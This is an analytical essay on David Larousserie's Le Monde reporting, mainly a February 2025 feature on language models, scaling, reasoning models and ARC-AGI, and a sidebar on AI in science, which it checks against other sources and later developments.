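# David Larousserie's reporting on artificial intelligence in Le Monde

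## Larousserie, the science supplement and AI in the French press

David Larousserie is a science journalist at *Le Monde*, one of France's main national dailies. He writes mainly for its weekly supplement, *Science & Médecine*. He had a byline there by June 2013, and his subjects have ranged from educational video games to the foundations of quantum physics. Larousserie and two colleagues (2025) wrote a long feature on artificial intelligence (AI), "Intelligence artificielle : jusqu'où ira-t-elle ?" ("Artificial intelligence: how far will it go?"), which the supplement ran a few days before an international AI summit in Paris.

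### Two articles from outside AI

A serious game is a video game built to teach, train or persuade, not just to entertain. In "Les jeux sérieux au banc d'essai" ("Serious games on the test bench"), Larousserie (2013) reported on E-Virtuoses, a serious-games conference in Valenciennes, in northern France. He begins with disagreement over the term. Julian Alvarez, of the University of Lille-I, defined a serious game by its useful purpose and by a market outside entertainment. Gilles Brougère, of Paris-XIII, answered that serious games are "everywhere and nowhere". Jean-François Carrasco, of the University of Nice, wanted to distinguish them from simulators, which in his view teach technical skills, while serious games teach ways of behaving. Without choosing between these views, Larousserie gives a working description of serious games as software that borrows scores, surprises and levels from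 video games for some other purpose. His examples include *Data Dealer*, in which the player gathers and sells personal data and so learns why it needs protecting.

He then asks whether the games work. He first gives the argument in favour, which is that play brings pleasure, pleasure brings motivation, and motivation improves learning. He ends it with "CQFD" (Q.E.D.), which seems ironic, because he goes straight on to look for evidence. The education authority of Aix-Marseille had run a two-year trial in 34 schools, with 100 pupils and teachers and a choice of eight games. It found that 86% of the teachers thought the games added something to their teaching, and 52% of the pupils thought they had learned something. These are opinions, not test scores, from a hundred people at most, and Larousserie doesn't point this out. The evidence for his medical example is stronger. Ali Amad and Thomas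 Fovet, of the regional hospital in Lille, told the conference about *Sparx*, a game for adolescents with depression, which a rigorous evaluation had found at least as effective as conventional therapy.

Sceptics get plenty of space. Michel Lavigne, of the University of Toulouse, had tried nearly twenty serious games with his students, who often found them only mildly playful and sometimes learned little. Some thought a film would have worked better. Hélène Michel, of the Grenoble business school, had tried many games with her students and got mostly bad reviews. She suspected that such students are attached to ordinary classroom ritual, and had started studying why the games failed.

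Lavigne also complained that some of the researchers who evaluate serious games have contracts with the companies that publish them. Larousserie agrees, writing that many of the speakers have ties to both research and industry. Details from earlier in the article support this. Carrasco was also a marketing consultant. Alvarez had helped to organise the conference and to set up a games laboratory for the local chamber of commerce, which was one of the conference's funders. Alvarez also contributed to the database of more than 2,800 games that Larousserie cites.

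Larousserie (2021) writes differently in his quantum physics feature, "Les nouveaux paradoxes de la physique quantique" ("The new paradoxes of quantum physics"), which began on the supplement's front page on 1 December 2021. He opens with a mock warning that what follows may shock, that the experiments are real, and that nobody should try this at home. He then states the paradoxes baldly and follows each with an order to the reader. After saying that facts are relative and depend on who observes them, he writes "Breathe", and after saying that effects can come before causes, he writes "Reread". Before stating the paradoxes, he reminds the reader that quantum mechanics is nearly a century old, that it describes nature extremely well, and that lasers and computer processors depend on it.

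Larousserie uses cats for most of his explanations. He tells readers that physicists really work with particles, most often photons (particles of light), which don't die or smile but do have a measurable property called polarisation. In his account of "Wigner's friend", a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend in a closed laboratory checks whether a cat is smiling or sulking. Before she looks, quantum theory describes the cat as a superposition, a combination of both states. Once she has looked, she has one definite answer. Wigner, standing outside, must still describe the whole laboratory as a superposition of a friend with a smiling cat and a friend with a sulking one, and in principle he could run an experiment to confirm it. The two people therefore have incompatible descriptions of the same event. Wigner tried to resolve the conflict by supposing that a conscious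 mind destroys the superposition.

In 2019 and 2020, teams in Scotland and Australia ran versions of the experiment with photons as the observers. The conflict appeared even though photons have no consciousness that could explain it. Larousserie concludes that two alternative realities can coexist. He adds only at the end that some physicists don't accept a photon as the kind of observer Wigner had in mind, and that the Australian team hopes to repeat the test with larger detectors. He takes the same approach to the "quantum switch", a device that puts the order of two operations into superposition. He reports first that a team in Vienna built one in 2017 and lost track of which operation came first, and then that physicists still disagree about what the experiment demonstrated. Cyril Branciard, of the Institut Néel in Grenoble, adds that these switches fall short of the threshold he and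 his colleagues had calculated for a stricter test of indefinite causal order. Larousserie includes all the caveats and states them accurately, but a reader who stops early will come away with the stronger version of each claim.

The feature ends on the same page as Larousserie's interview with Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at France's atomic energy commission. Larousserie asked whether the aura of mystery around quantum mechanics is a nuisance, and what the risks are of maintaining it. Grinbaum said that laypeople lump all mysteries together and may end up with "quantum medicine", and that exaggerated promises could breed the kind of distrust that nanotechnology met. He wanted people to move on from Schrödinger's cat and talk about what engineers can do with the physics. His criticism sits awkwardly beside a two-page feature full of cats, and Larousserie deserves credit for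 asking the question.

### AI in the French press, 2012–2022

French newspapers were already writing a great deal about AI before chatbots became famous. *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, a study by Panos Tsimpoukis in the *Journal of Science Communication*, draws on 13,795 articles that nine national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, including 2,113 from *Le Monde*. The study also includes 3,599,335 posts from X (formerly Twitter) and 63,213 from Facebook. Tsimpoukis searched for "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning" (the use of neural networks with many layers), and on X also for the hashtag #AI.

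Millions of posts are too many to read, so Tsimpoukis used software that cuts texts into short segments and groups the segments whose words appear together more often than chance would predict. A group full of words like "camera", "police" and "freedoms" would point to articles that treat AI as a matter of surveillance. Tsimpoukis takes each group as a frame, a particular way of selecting and presenting the subject. A second measure compares the vocabularies of whole newspapers. Another program extracted the names of people and organisations from the articles and linked those that appeared together more than 30 times. Tsimpoukis also mapped which X users retweeted one another.

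In 2015 an open letter about autonomous weapons, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others, brought the risks of AI into the newspapers. The number of press articles jumped in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy and the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on the subject. Between 2016 and 2019, frames about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the press material. Another 18% concerned the international economy and the large American and Chinese technology companies.

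Four clusters of names dominated press coverage in those years: the big technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and the defence and aerospace industry. The one exception was a small cluster around the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, the CGT trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. Tsimpoukis concludes that industry and government sources "monopolise" the discussion. Earlier research on British and Dutch newspapers had also found that industry featured heavily.

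"Monopolise" seems too strong. A count of names doesn't distinguish quotation from criticism, so an article attacking Google adds to its total just as one about a product launch does. Also, about half of the press articles come from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, which one would expect to write about companies. The study does show who the articles were about, which is a weaker but still useful finding.

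Dissent became more visible towards the end of the decade, and press coverage of it centred on facial recognition. Nice tested the technology at its carnival in 2019, and opposition councillors asked what would happen once the software was connected to databases. From 2020 the newspapers split along political lines. *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *La Croix* and *L'Humanité* shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy.

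Social media had different critics. On X between 2020 and 2022, a cluster of far-right users and accounts spreading misinformation made up 4.36% of the network, while technology critics and left-leaning users made up 1.71%. The first group tied AI to vaccines and a supposed plan to enslave humanity. The second discussed Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had written about bias in language models. On Facebook, conspiracy theories accounted for 9.38% of the material in those years, and cryptocurrency and automated trading for nearly twice that. Tsimpoukis also noted that no frame dealt with AI's environmental impact or the poorly visible piecework of preparing its data.

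These findings describe the press as a whole. Tsimpoukis did not single out the science supplement or any of its journalists, so the results can't show whether Larousserie followed the general pattern. The press articles stop in June 2022 and the Facebook posts in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The February 2025 feature

*Science & Médecine* gave its front page to AI on Wednesday 5 February 2025, when chatbots had been a public subject for more than two years. The feature starts there, under a photograph of a robot head with Albert Einstein's features, and fills most of pages 4 and 5. The rest of the issue covers other science news, including a new form of radiotherapy and salts from the asteroid Bennu. AI had just returned to the headlines after OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure and the Chinese company DeepSeek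 released a cheaper rival to the American models. The summit followed on 10 and 11 February. Larousserie and colleagues present their article as a "necessarily provisional and partial" stocktaking. Their introduction raises several open questions, including AI's environmental impact, which Tsimpoukis had found missing from earlier coverage.

The byline lists David Larousserie and Nicolas Six, "avec" ("with") their *Le Monde* colleague Alexandre Piquard, whose surname appears as "Picard" in the issue's text. The "avec" suggests that Piquard contributed less, but the layout doesn't show who wrote which passage. Page 4 also has a separate sidebar on AI in scientific research, signed only "D. L."

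One shared feature and one short sidebar from a single issue are a small sample of Larousserie's work on AI. They show how he and two colleagues explained the technology at the time, whom they quoted and where they expressed doubts, but not how often he writes about AI or whether his views have changed as the models improved. The sidebar is the better guide to his own views and wording.

### Neural networks and language models

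The feature is mostly about language models, and a few terms make it easier to follow. A *neural network* is a large mathematical function built from many small, similar units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. It then applies a simple rule to the total, such as "if it is below zero, output zero", and passes the result to further units. The weights make up most of the network's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes.

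A *language model* today is almost always a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". Models with billions of parameters are called *large language models*, or LLMs.

*Training* is the search for good parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A program feeds the network real text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text.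 Companies then usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

*Inference* is the use of a trained model. Larousserie and colleagues describe it as activating the model's billions of parameters, which stay fixed after training. A conversation therefore doesn't change them. The model produces a token, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Longer answers therefore take more computation.

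## How Larousserie explains language models and their limits

### The race for size

Larousserie and colleagues begin with language models' scores on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 25%. In 2020 the best model answered 48.9% of the questions correctly. The best score reached 60% two years later, 74.1% at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 86.4% less than six months after that. By February 2025 it was above 88%.

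The journalists call this progress constant, "if one believes the tests", and put "intelligence" in quotation marks. But the MMLU scores they cite rose unevenly, by about 12 points in under six months and then by only about two in more than a year and a half. Scores can't rise much once models get nearly everything right, so the slowdown probably has more to do with the test than with the models. The article doesn't mention that MMLU had little left to measure by 2025.

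Larousserie and colleagues then describe a general law that emerged from experiments. In 2020 and 2022, teams at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, linked a model's performance to its size and to the amount of text in its training. Researchers call such regularities *scaling laws*. The article gives no formula, but the DeepMind team's is short:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the average prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, and the team fitted the other constants to its experiments. Both exponents were about 0.3, so doubling *N* shrinks the term *A*/*N*ᵃ by about a fifth. Each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before, but companies can predict the reduction before they pay to train the model.

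The journalists compare this scaling law to Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of chips doubles every eighteen months, and add that the size of models doubles about every six months. The comparison conflates a scaling law, which relates error to size and doesn't involve time, with the rate at which models grow, which depends on how much companies choose to spend.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Larousserie and colleagues place it near the top for size among models from companies that publish such figures. They report that it needed less computing to develop, which they say puts its rivals' "délirants" ("insane") investments in perspective. They credit an improved architecture but don't describe it. Much of the saving comes from splitting the network into parts called experts and using only a few of them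 for each token, so only about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The journalists write that the model needs all 671 billion "to function", which gives the wrong idea of its running costs. They also warn that DeepSeek's software has deliberate gaps in its knowledge because of Chinese censorship.

In *Un « moment DeepSeek » ?*, a note for the French think tank IFRI, Pajot (2025) also wrote that DeepSeek's success called the race for computing power into question. But Pajot saw that success as more an optimisation of existing methods than a revolution, and said doubts persisted about the company's figures, whereas Larousserie and colleagues report the lower computing needs as fact.

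### "Bigger is better" and its critics

The race for size had irritated some researchers well before DeepSeek. In September 2024, Gaël Varoquaux of Inria (France's national institute for computer science), Alexandra Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal put an article online against the idea that "bigger is better". Varoquaux told the journalists that the three don't deny the scaling laws but dispute that large models are useful for many practical tasks. They argue that in medical imaging, data science, computer vision and language processing, the gains from increasing size level off, and that where alternatives exist, they are often better.

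Varoquaux also complained that the race narrows research. He thinks the field neglects causation, for example, which is vital in health. "We need research to attack these problems, not bigger models," he said. Hospital records might show, for instance, that patients on a certain drug die more often. A larger model may predict those deaths more accurately without showing whether the drug causes them or doctors give it to the sickest patients.

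This is a good argument against using the largest model for everything, but a weaker one against building it, because a large general model can also do jobs for which nobody has made a special tool. Larousserie and colleagues write that the debate over further growth "rages", but they quote nobody who defends it. They also identify Varoquaux only by his post at Inria. Varoquaux writes in *About me* that he co-founded scikit-learn, a widely used toolbox for machine learning, and is chief science officer of Probabl, a company built around it. His research includes causal inference. These ties don't make him wrong, but they give him a professional stake in the alternatives, and Larousserie had pointed out similar ties among serious-games researchers in 2013.

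The journalists cite ModernBERT, which LightOn, Hugging Face, Answer.ai and Johns Hopkins University released in December 2024, as an example of a good small model. It updates BERT, a Google model that the article calls a "dinosaur" and the first incarnation of the *transformer*, the neural network design behind most current language models, although OpenAI's first GPT, also a transformer, came out a few months before BERT. For each token, a transformer computes how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from them accordingly. ModernBERT has fewer than 500 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's total, and runs on a modest graphics card. Larousserie and colleagues report that it excels at finding names and other entities in texts and at retrieving information.

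They don't explain that BERT and ModernBERT can't hold a conversation. BERT learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides rather than by predicting the next token, so it is suited to sorting and searching documents, not writing them. ModernBERT therefore supports Varoquaux's point about practical tasks, but it doesn't show that a small model can replace a large one for every task.

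The supply of text may limit growth in any case. The research group Epoch AI projected that models could use up the available stock between 2026 and 2032. In the DeepMind formula, if *D* stops growing, the term *B*/*D*ᵇ stays constant however large the model becomes. Larousserie and colleagues mention several ways to get more from the same resources, including newer architectures such as Mamba and Hyena and systems that work on letters instead of tokens.

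### Distillation and open weights

Another way to save is *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek had its own R1, which has 671 billion parameters like V3, write out solutions to many problems, and then trained existing, smaller models on them. These were versions of two open-source models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Larousserie and colleagues confuse the roles when they write that DeepSeek turned Llama and Qwen into models up to 440 times smaller that imitate their performance. The figure of 440 fits a comparison with R1, since 671 billion divided by 440 is about 1.5 billion, the size of the smallest Qwen model DeepSeek used.

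DeepSeek could do this because Llama and Qwen are *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It had to adjust those parameters itself, and OpenAI allows that for a closed model such as o1 only through its own service. The journalists' term, "open source", overstates how open the models are, because Meta and Alibaba hadn't published the training text.

Published methods also help outsiders understand closed systems. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a puzzle test for AI, had to guess how OpenAI's reasoning models worked. In January 2025 it wrote that DeepSeek's research made its guesses better informed. Larousserie and his colleagues face the same difficulty and rely on OpenAI's own announcements for how performance grows with "reasoning" time.

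### Longer answers instead of larger models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a *reasoning model*, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Larousserie and colleagues think it had more potential to change the field than any of the new architectures, but they write, without explaining why, that people "improperly" describe it as able to "reason". Varoquaux is less strict about the word. In *AI posts*, a list of his essays and newspaper columns, he writes that the most powerful conversational AIs reason by breaking a complex task into simpler ones, although he asks in another column whether such systems reason or recite.

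The journalists trace the technique to Google, which published it in January 2022 under the name "chain of thought". They explain it with a small problem: how many keystrokes does it take to type all the numbers from 1 to 500? The model sorts the numbers by length. There are 9 with one digit, 90 with two (10 to 99) and 401 with three (100 to 500), so the answer is 9 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3 = 1,392. It's a well-chosen example. Each step is school arithmetic, but few people could give the total at once, and it is easy to write 400 instead of 401 by forgetting that both 100 and 500 count. (Spaces between the numbers would add another 499 keystrokes.)

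Larousserie and colleagues say that this breakdown improves the final answer, but they don't explain why. It helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token. If the model has to produce "1,392" straight away, it must do all the counting in the few passes through the network that produce those characters. If it first writes that there are 401 three-digit numbers, later passes can use that result because it is now part of the text. Writing two hundred tokens of working gives the model two hundred more passes before it has to answer.

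Extra computing during inference can replace some training. According to the article, a DeepMind team had found five weeks before OpenAI's announcement that lengthening inference improves performance, much as additional training time does. More training makes a model more likely to get the answer right at the first attempt, while more inference lets a less well-trained model work through the problem, detect a mistake and try another approach. But longer inference can't supply a fact that was in neither the training text nor the question. Replacing training with inference also changes who pays and when, because a company pays for training once, while somebody pays for every long answer.

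Google's 2022 method put worked examples in the question for the model to imitate. OpenAI, and later DeepSeek, trained this behaviour into their models with *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-reward technique DeepMind had used to win at Go in 2016. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and a program rewards the attempts that end correctly and adjusts the parameters to make similar ones more likely. Larousserie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better on some complex problems that call for logic but answer more slowly. ARC Prize found that an early reasoning model, o1-preview, was about as accurate on its puzzles as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took about ten times as long.

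### LeCun's and Chollet's doubts

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought language models would not be enough to build more intelligent systems. He believed such systems would need to handle abstraction, make plans, invent new solutions and represent the physical world and its laws. "Don't work on LLMs!" he told an audience at the University of Geneva on 11 October 2024. He expected the fashion for them to pass within five years.

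LeCun wants a neural network to learn a model of the world. One simple method is to show it videos of falling objects and train it to generate new ones in which objects fall realistically, but Larousserie and colleagues report that the images go wrong after a few seconds. LeCun's alternative is "joint embedding", which they describe as learning an abstract representation that only the machine "understands". One network turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers and does the same for the stretch that follows. A second network then predicts the later list from the earlier one. Nobody can predict every flutter of a falling leaf, so a model that has to generate every pixel will get details wrong. Predicting only the list lets the model ignore the flutter and still represent the fall. However, the first network could give every video the same list, which would make the predictions always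 correct but useless, so researchers have to add rules to prevent this.

The journalists return to LeCun when they discuss robots, quoting his remark at Davos in January 2024 that a cat understands the physical world far better than the best AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gives them the practical example of teaching a robot to pick up a glass without breaking it, which is hard because glasses come in countless sizes, shapes and materials. Huang suggests combining a few filmed demonstrations with thousands of simulated variations. That only works if the simulated physics is accurate, so robot makers have a commercial reason to want something like LeCun's world model whether or not he is right about language models.

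François Chollet, a French engineer formerly at Google, told a conference in Seattle in August 2024 that the field needed new ideas and that people working on LLMs wouldn't supply them. He had already devised a test, ARC-AGI, to measure what he thought was missing. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or filling in an outline. The person or program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and memorised knowledge is little help.

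Larousserie and colleagues report that neither o1 nor DeepSeek shone on the test, with 20% to 30% for o1 and 15% for DeepSeek, while humans can exceed 95%. "But", they go on, OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 in December 2024 that reached 88%, and they give that number an exclamation mark. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded and which publishes the test, gives these scores, with the average number of tokens and the average cost for one puzzle:

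| System | Score in the article | Score from ARC Prize | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15% | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20–30% | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 20–30% | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | not given | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3 preview, low computing | not given | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3 preview, high computing | up to 88% | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

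The article's numbers are right apart from the missing top score for o1, but it leaves out the cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% within the organisers' $10,000 limit, and 87.5% for a run with about 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that even the cheaper version cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles. At 172 times that rate, the stronger version would have cost over a million dollars. These costs are rough, since Data Phoenix later put the cheaper version at around $200 a puzzle, ten times ARC Prize's figure. Even so, the difference between the two runs would have been a striking example of what the journalists had just explained, that performance grows with inference time.

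OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, though not on the puzzles used for these scores. In April 2025, after the article came out, ARC Prize added that the o3 OpenAI released was not the version it had tested. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the human figure comes from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on a separate private set of puzzles. "Can exceed 95%" is therefore fair, but the figure isn't an average for the population.

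The article's treatment of Chollet is odder, because it quotes him as a sceptic and then, a few lines later, quotes his praise for o3 without telling readers it is his. It attributes the praise to the test's blog, which it says "soberly" welcomed an important and surprising step. "Soberly" doesn't fit the English original, which Willison (2024) reproduced under Chollet's name. Chollet wrote of a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", meaning a sudden jump, and said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He added that OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to rise from 0%, with GPT-3 in 2020, to 5%, with GPT-4o in 2024. The French version also says o3 performed tasks never seen before in models like ChatGPT, whereas Chollet credited it with a new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

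Chollet still had doubts. Larousserie and colleagues report that he considers current models good at representing and organising knowledge, and wants to combine them with systems that search for "programs". For one of his grid puzzles, a program might be "find the largest shape, reflect it, colour it red", which a computer can immediately test on the example pairs. But 100 basic operations already allow ten billion five-step programs, so a neural network could suggest which to try first. Chollet founded a company, Ndea, in January 2025 to pursue such ideas.

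The article mentions that harder puzzles were coming. Chollet expected them to be difficult for o3, with a score perhaps under 30% even with heavy computing, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Data Phoenix reported first scores of 0.3% for R1 and an estimated 4% for o3 on its low setting. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. Chollet's forecast was, if anything, too high, and o3's drop from 75.7% on the earlier puzzles supports his view that a high score on one set of puzzles is not general intelligence.

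### Agents, and the open questions in late 2026

Larousserie and colleagues found the new models useful even if they aren't intelligent, chiefly for *agents*, programs that plan and carry out several tasks, such as finding a train and buying the ticket, with tools like a web browser or a calculator. Laurent Daudet, president of LightOn, which had just begun selling agents, told them that coordinating the tasks is the hard part. His company uses reasoning techniques for this, but must weigh their cost and slowness against the quality of the results. An agent that operates ordinary software also has to interpret the screen, and the journalists judged that models still made too many mistakes with images in most uses.

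Performance has kept rising since then. Varoquaux writes that OpenAI's systems are solving one famous mathematical problem after another, and that an AI disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years. This is strong evidence against the idea that such systems can't find new solutions, though Varoquaux also reports that researchers recognise some results as their own unfinished work, which they had explored with the same tools. Agents that combine tools have become common. LeCun has not changed his position. News of his departure from Meta came in November 2025, and Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank on digital policy, recalls that the stated reason was to work on world models instead of LLMs. His five-year forecast runs until 2029, and the period in which Epoch AI thought the supply of text might run out has only just begun. Success in mathematics also doesn't settle whether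 a model that learns mainly from text can understand a falling glass.

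## Reporting on AI as a tool of science

The sidebar that Larousserie signed alone, "Des progrès rapides pour les sciences" ("Rapid progress for the sciences"), is about 600 words long, and most of the systems it mentions are not chatbots.

### The two Nobel Prizes of 2024

Larousserie begins with two Nobel Prizes that he thinks underlined the close ties between AI and science. In chemistry, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In physics, Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won for their 1980s work on neural networks.

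A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold takes in the order of the amino acids, written as a string of letters, and predicts where each atom sits in space, with a score for how reliable each part of the prediction is likely to be. The 2020 version first searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network then refines an estimate of how every pair of positions is related, and a second network turns the result into coordinates. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment and placed in a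 public archive.

Larousserie writes only that AlphaFold "improved" such predictions, which understates the change. In *Prix Nobel de chimie 2024*, Aguéro-Pizzolo, Bettler and Gouet (2025) call it a revolution in structural biology and mention a library of nearly 200 million predicted structures. That is more than a thousand times the number AlphaFold learned from. These are still predictions, and they show a protein's likely resting shape, not how the chain folds or how the finished protein moves.

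Larousserie also leaves out the third chemistry laureate, David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington. Baker received half the prize for computational protein design, while Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half, according to Physics World's *Pioneers of AI-based protein-structure prediction share 2024 chemistry Nobel prize* (2024). He works on the reverse problem, starting from a shape and searching for a sequence that will fold into it. In 2003 his team presented a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Their software scored candidate sequences with an energy formula based partly on how atoms attract and repel one another, and his laboratory took up neural networks only later. The omission is understandable in a short article about AI, but it makes the chemistry prize look like an award for AI alone.

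The physics prize went the other way, to ideas that AI had taken from physics. As ENS's *Prix Nobel de physique 2024* explains, Hopfield and Hinton built on concepts from statistical physics, which studies how large numbers of particles behave together. In Hopfield's network of 1982, each unit *s* is either +1 or −1, and every state of the network has an energy:

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of units, and the weights *w* are chosen so that stored pictures have low energy. Starting from a damaged picture, the network flips one unit at a time whenever that lowers the energy. It stops when no flip would lower it further, usually at the original picture. Hinton and his collaborators added chance in their "Boltzmann machine", where a state of energy *E* occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), the formula physicists use for particles at temperature *T*.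 Training adjusts the weights until the network's states resemble the examples.

### From weather forecasts to ancient scrolls

Larousserie's other examples include weather tools from Google and Nvidia, which he says now rival traditional forecasting. In traditional forecasting, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. DeepMind's GenCast, from December 2024, instead learned from decades of past weather. It starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. Different noise gives a different possible forecast.

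In mathematics he names DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which he says solve complex problems. Together they had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The problems are very hard, but they are set for secondary-school pupils and have known answers. Readers could easily take "complex" to mean research problems.

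Models pick out rare events from large amounts of data in particle physics and the search for gravitational waves. Bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second in the collider at CERN, near Geneva, and physicists can keep only a tiny fraction of the recordings. Astronomers are preparing programs to steer future telescopes.

The quantum example is the most ambitious. From 2016, physicists developed neural-network methods that "promise", in Larousserie's word, to solve the problem of many interacting particles. This would let researchers predict a material's properties without making it, perhaps before quantum computers can. The problem is hard because of its size. If each particle has two possible states, a full description of 50 particles takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a million billion. A neural network can replace that list by computing the number for any given arrangement of the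 particles when it is needed. The method works only if a network of manageable size can approximate the list well, and nobody can guarantee that for every material.

Larousserie is vaguest about medicine. He refers to successes "or promising first steps" in diagnosis, in finding new molecules and in choosing treatments, without naming any. Promising first steps are not evidence that a treatment helps patients, which he had looked for in his 2013 article on serious games. For archaeology, he mentions the deciphering of parchments, though the best-known case at the time involved papyrus scrolls from Herculaneum, charred by the eruption of Vesuvius. Nobody can unroll them, so prize-winning students trained models to find traces of ink in X-ray scans.

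The main feature includes another example that isn't in the sidebar. In November 2024 a Stanford team described a "Virtual Lab" in which an AI "lab head" directed three other AI agents, a "computer scientist", a "chemist" and a "critic", in a search for molecules that act against variants of the Covid-19 virus. Larousserie and colleagues warn that the team's article had not been peer reviewed, but they don't say how well the molecules worked.

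### More than a question to ChatGPT

After the list, Larousserie adds that these innovations are not a matter of typing a request into ChatGPT, as a teenager would for a sum. The French, "toutes ces innovations ne relèvent pas", can mean that none of them comes from such a request or that not all of them do. Like ChatGPT, AlphaFold uses a transformer, but it combines it with other components. Weather models borrow from image generation. Some applications use no language model at all and rely on reinforcement learning or on "geometric" deep learning, which works on data arranged as networks of linked points. They often depend on databases that academic researchers have built up over years, and they take account of known laws of nature.

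AlphaFold fits most of this account, though it relies less on the laws of nature. It doesn't take questions in words, and it could not have been trained without the public archive of protein structures. Its designers built some of the geometry of protein chains into the network, and a final step can use physical forces to separate atoms that are too close together, but the system learned most of what it does from examples. GenCast contains no equations for the movement of air. Its physics came indirectly, from training data that European forecasters had made by combining observations with a conventional weather model.

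The mathematical examples fit Larousserie's distinction between chatbots and scientific AI less well, because both contain language models. The two categories already overlapped when he drew it. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a second program uses fixed rules to work out what follows from them. AlphaProof combines a language model with reinforcement learning and writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Stanford's Virtual Lab mixed the two even more, since its agents ran on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and used AlphaFold and Baker's software as tools.

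In 2026 it largely disappeared in pure mathematics. Peyré (2026) lists the main events in *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*. In September an OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A month later the company released more than 700 manuscripts on hundreds of problems. On 20 November Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with its Claude system. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Collas (2026) had already written in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that large language models were solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens.

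If Larousserie meant that none of the advances came from a general language model, he was roughly right in February 2025 but would be wrong now. Using a few thousand dollars of computing is still very different from asking a teenager's question, so his picture of how people use the tools has held up better than his contrast between the tools. That contrast could also fail more easily in mathematics than in medicine, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, while a new drug has to be tried on patients however good the model that proposed it.

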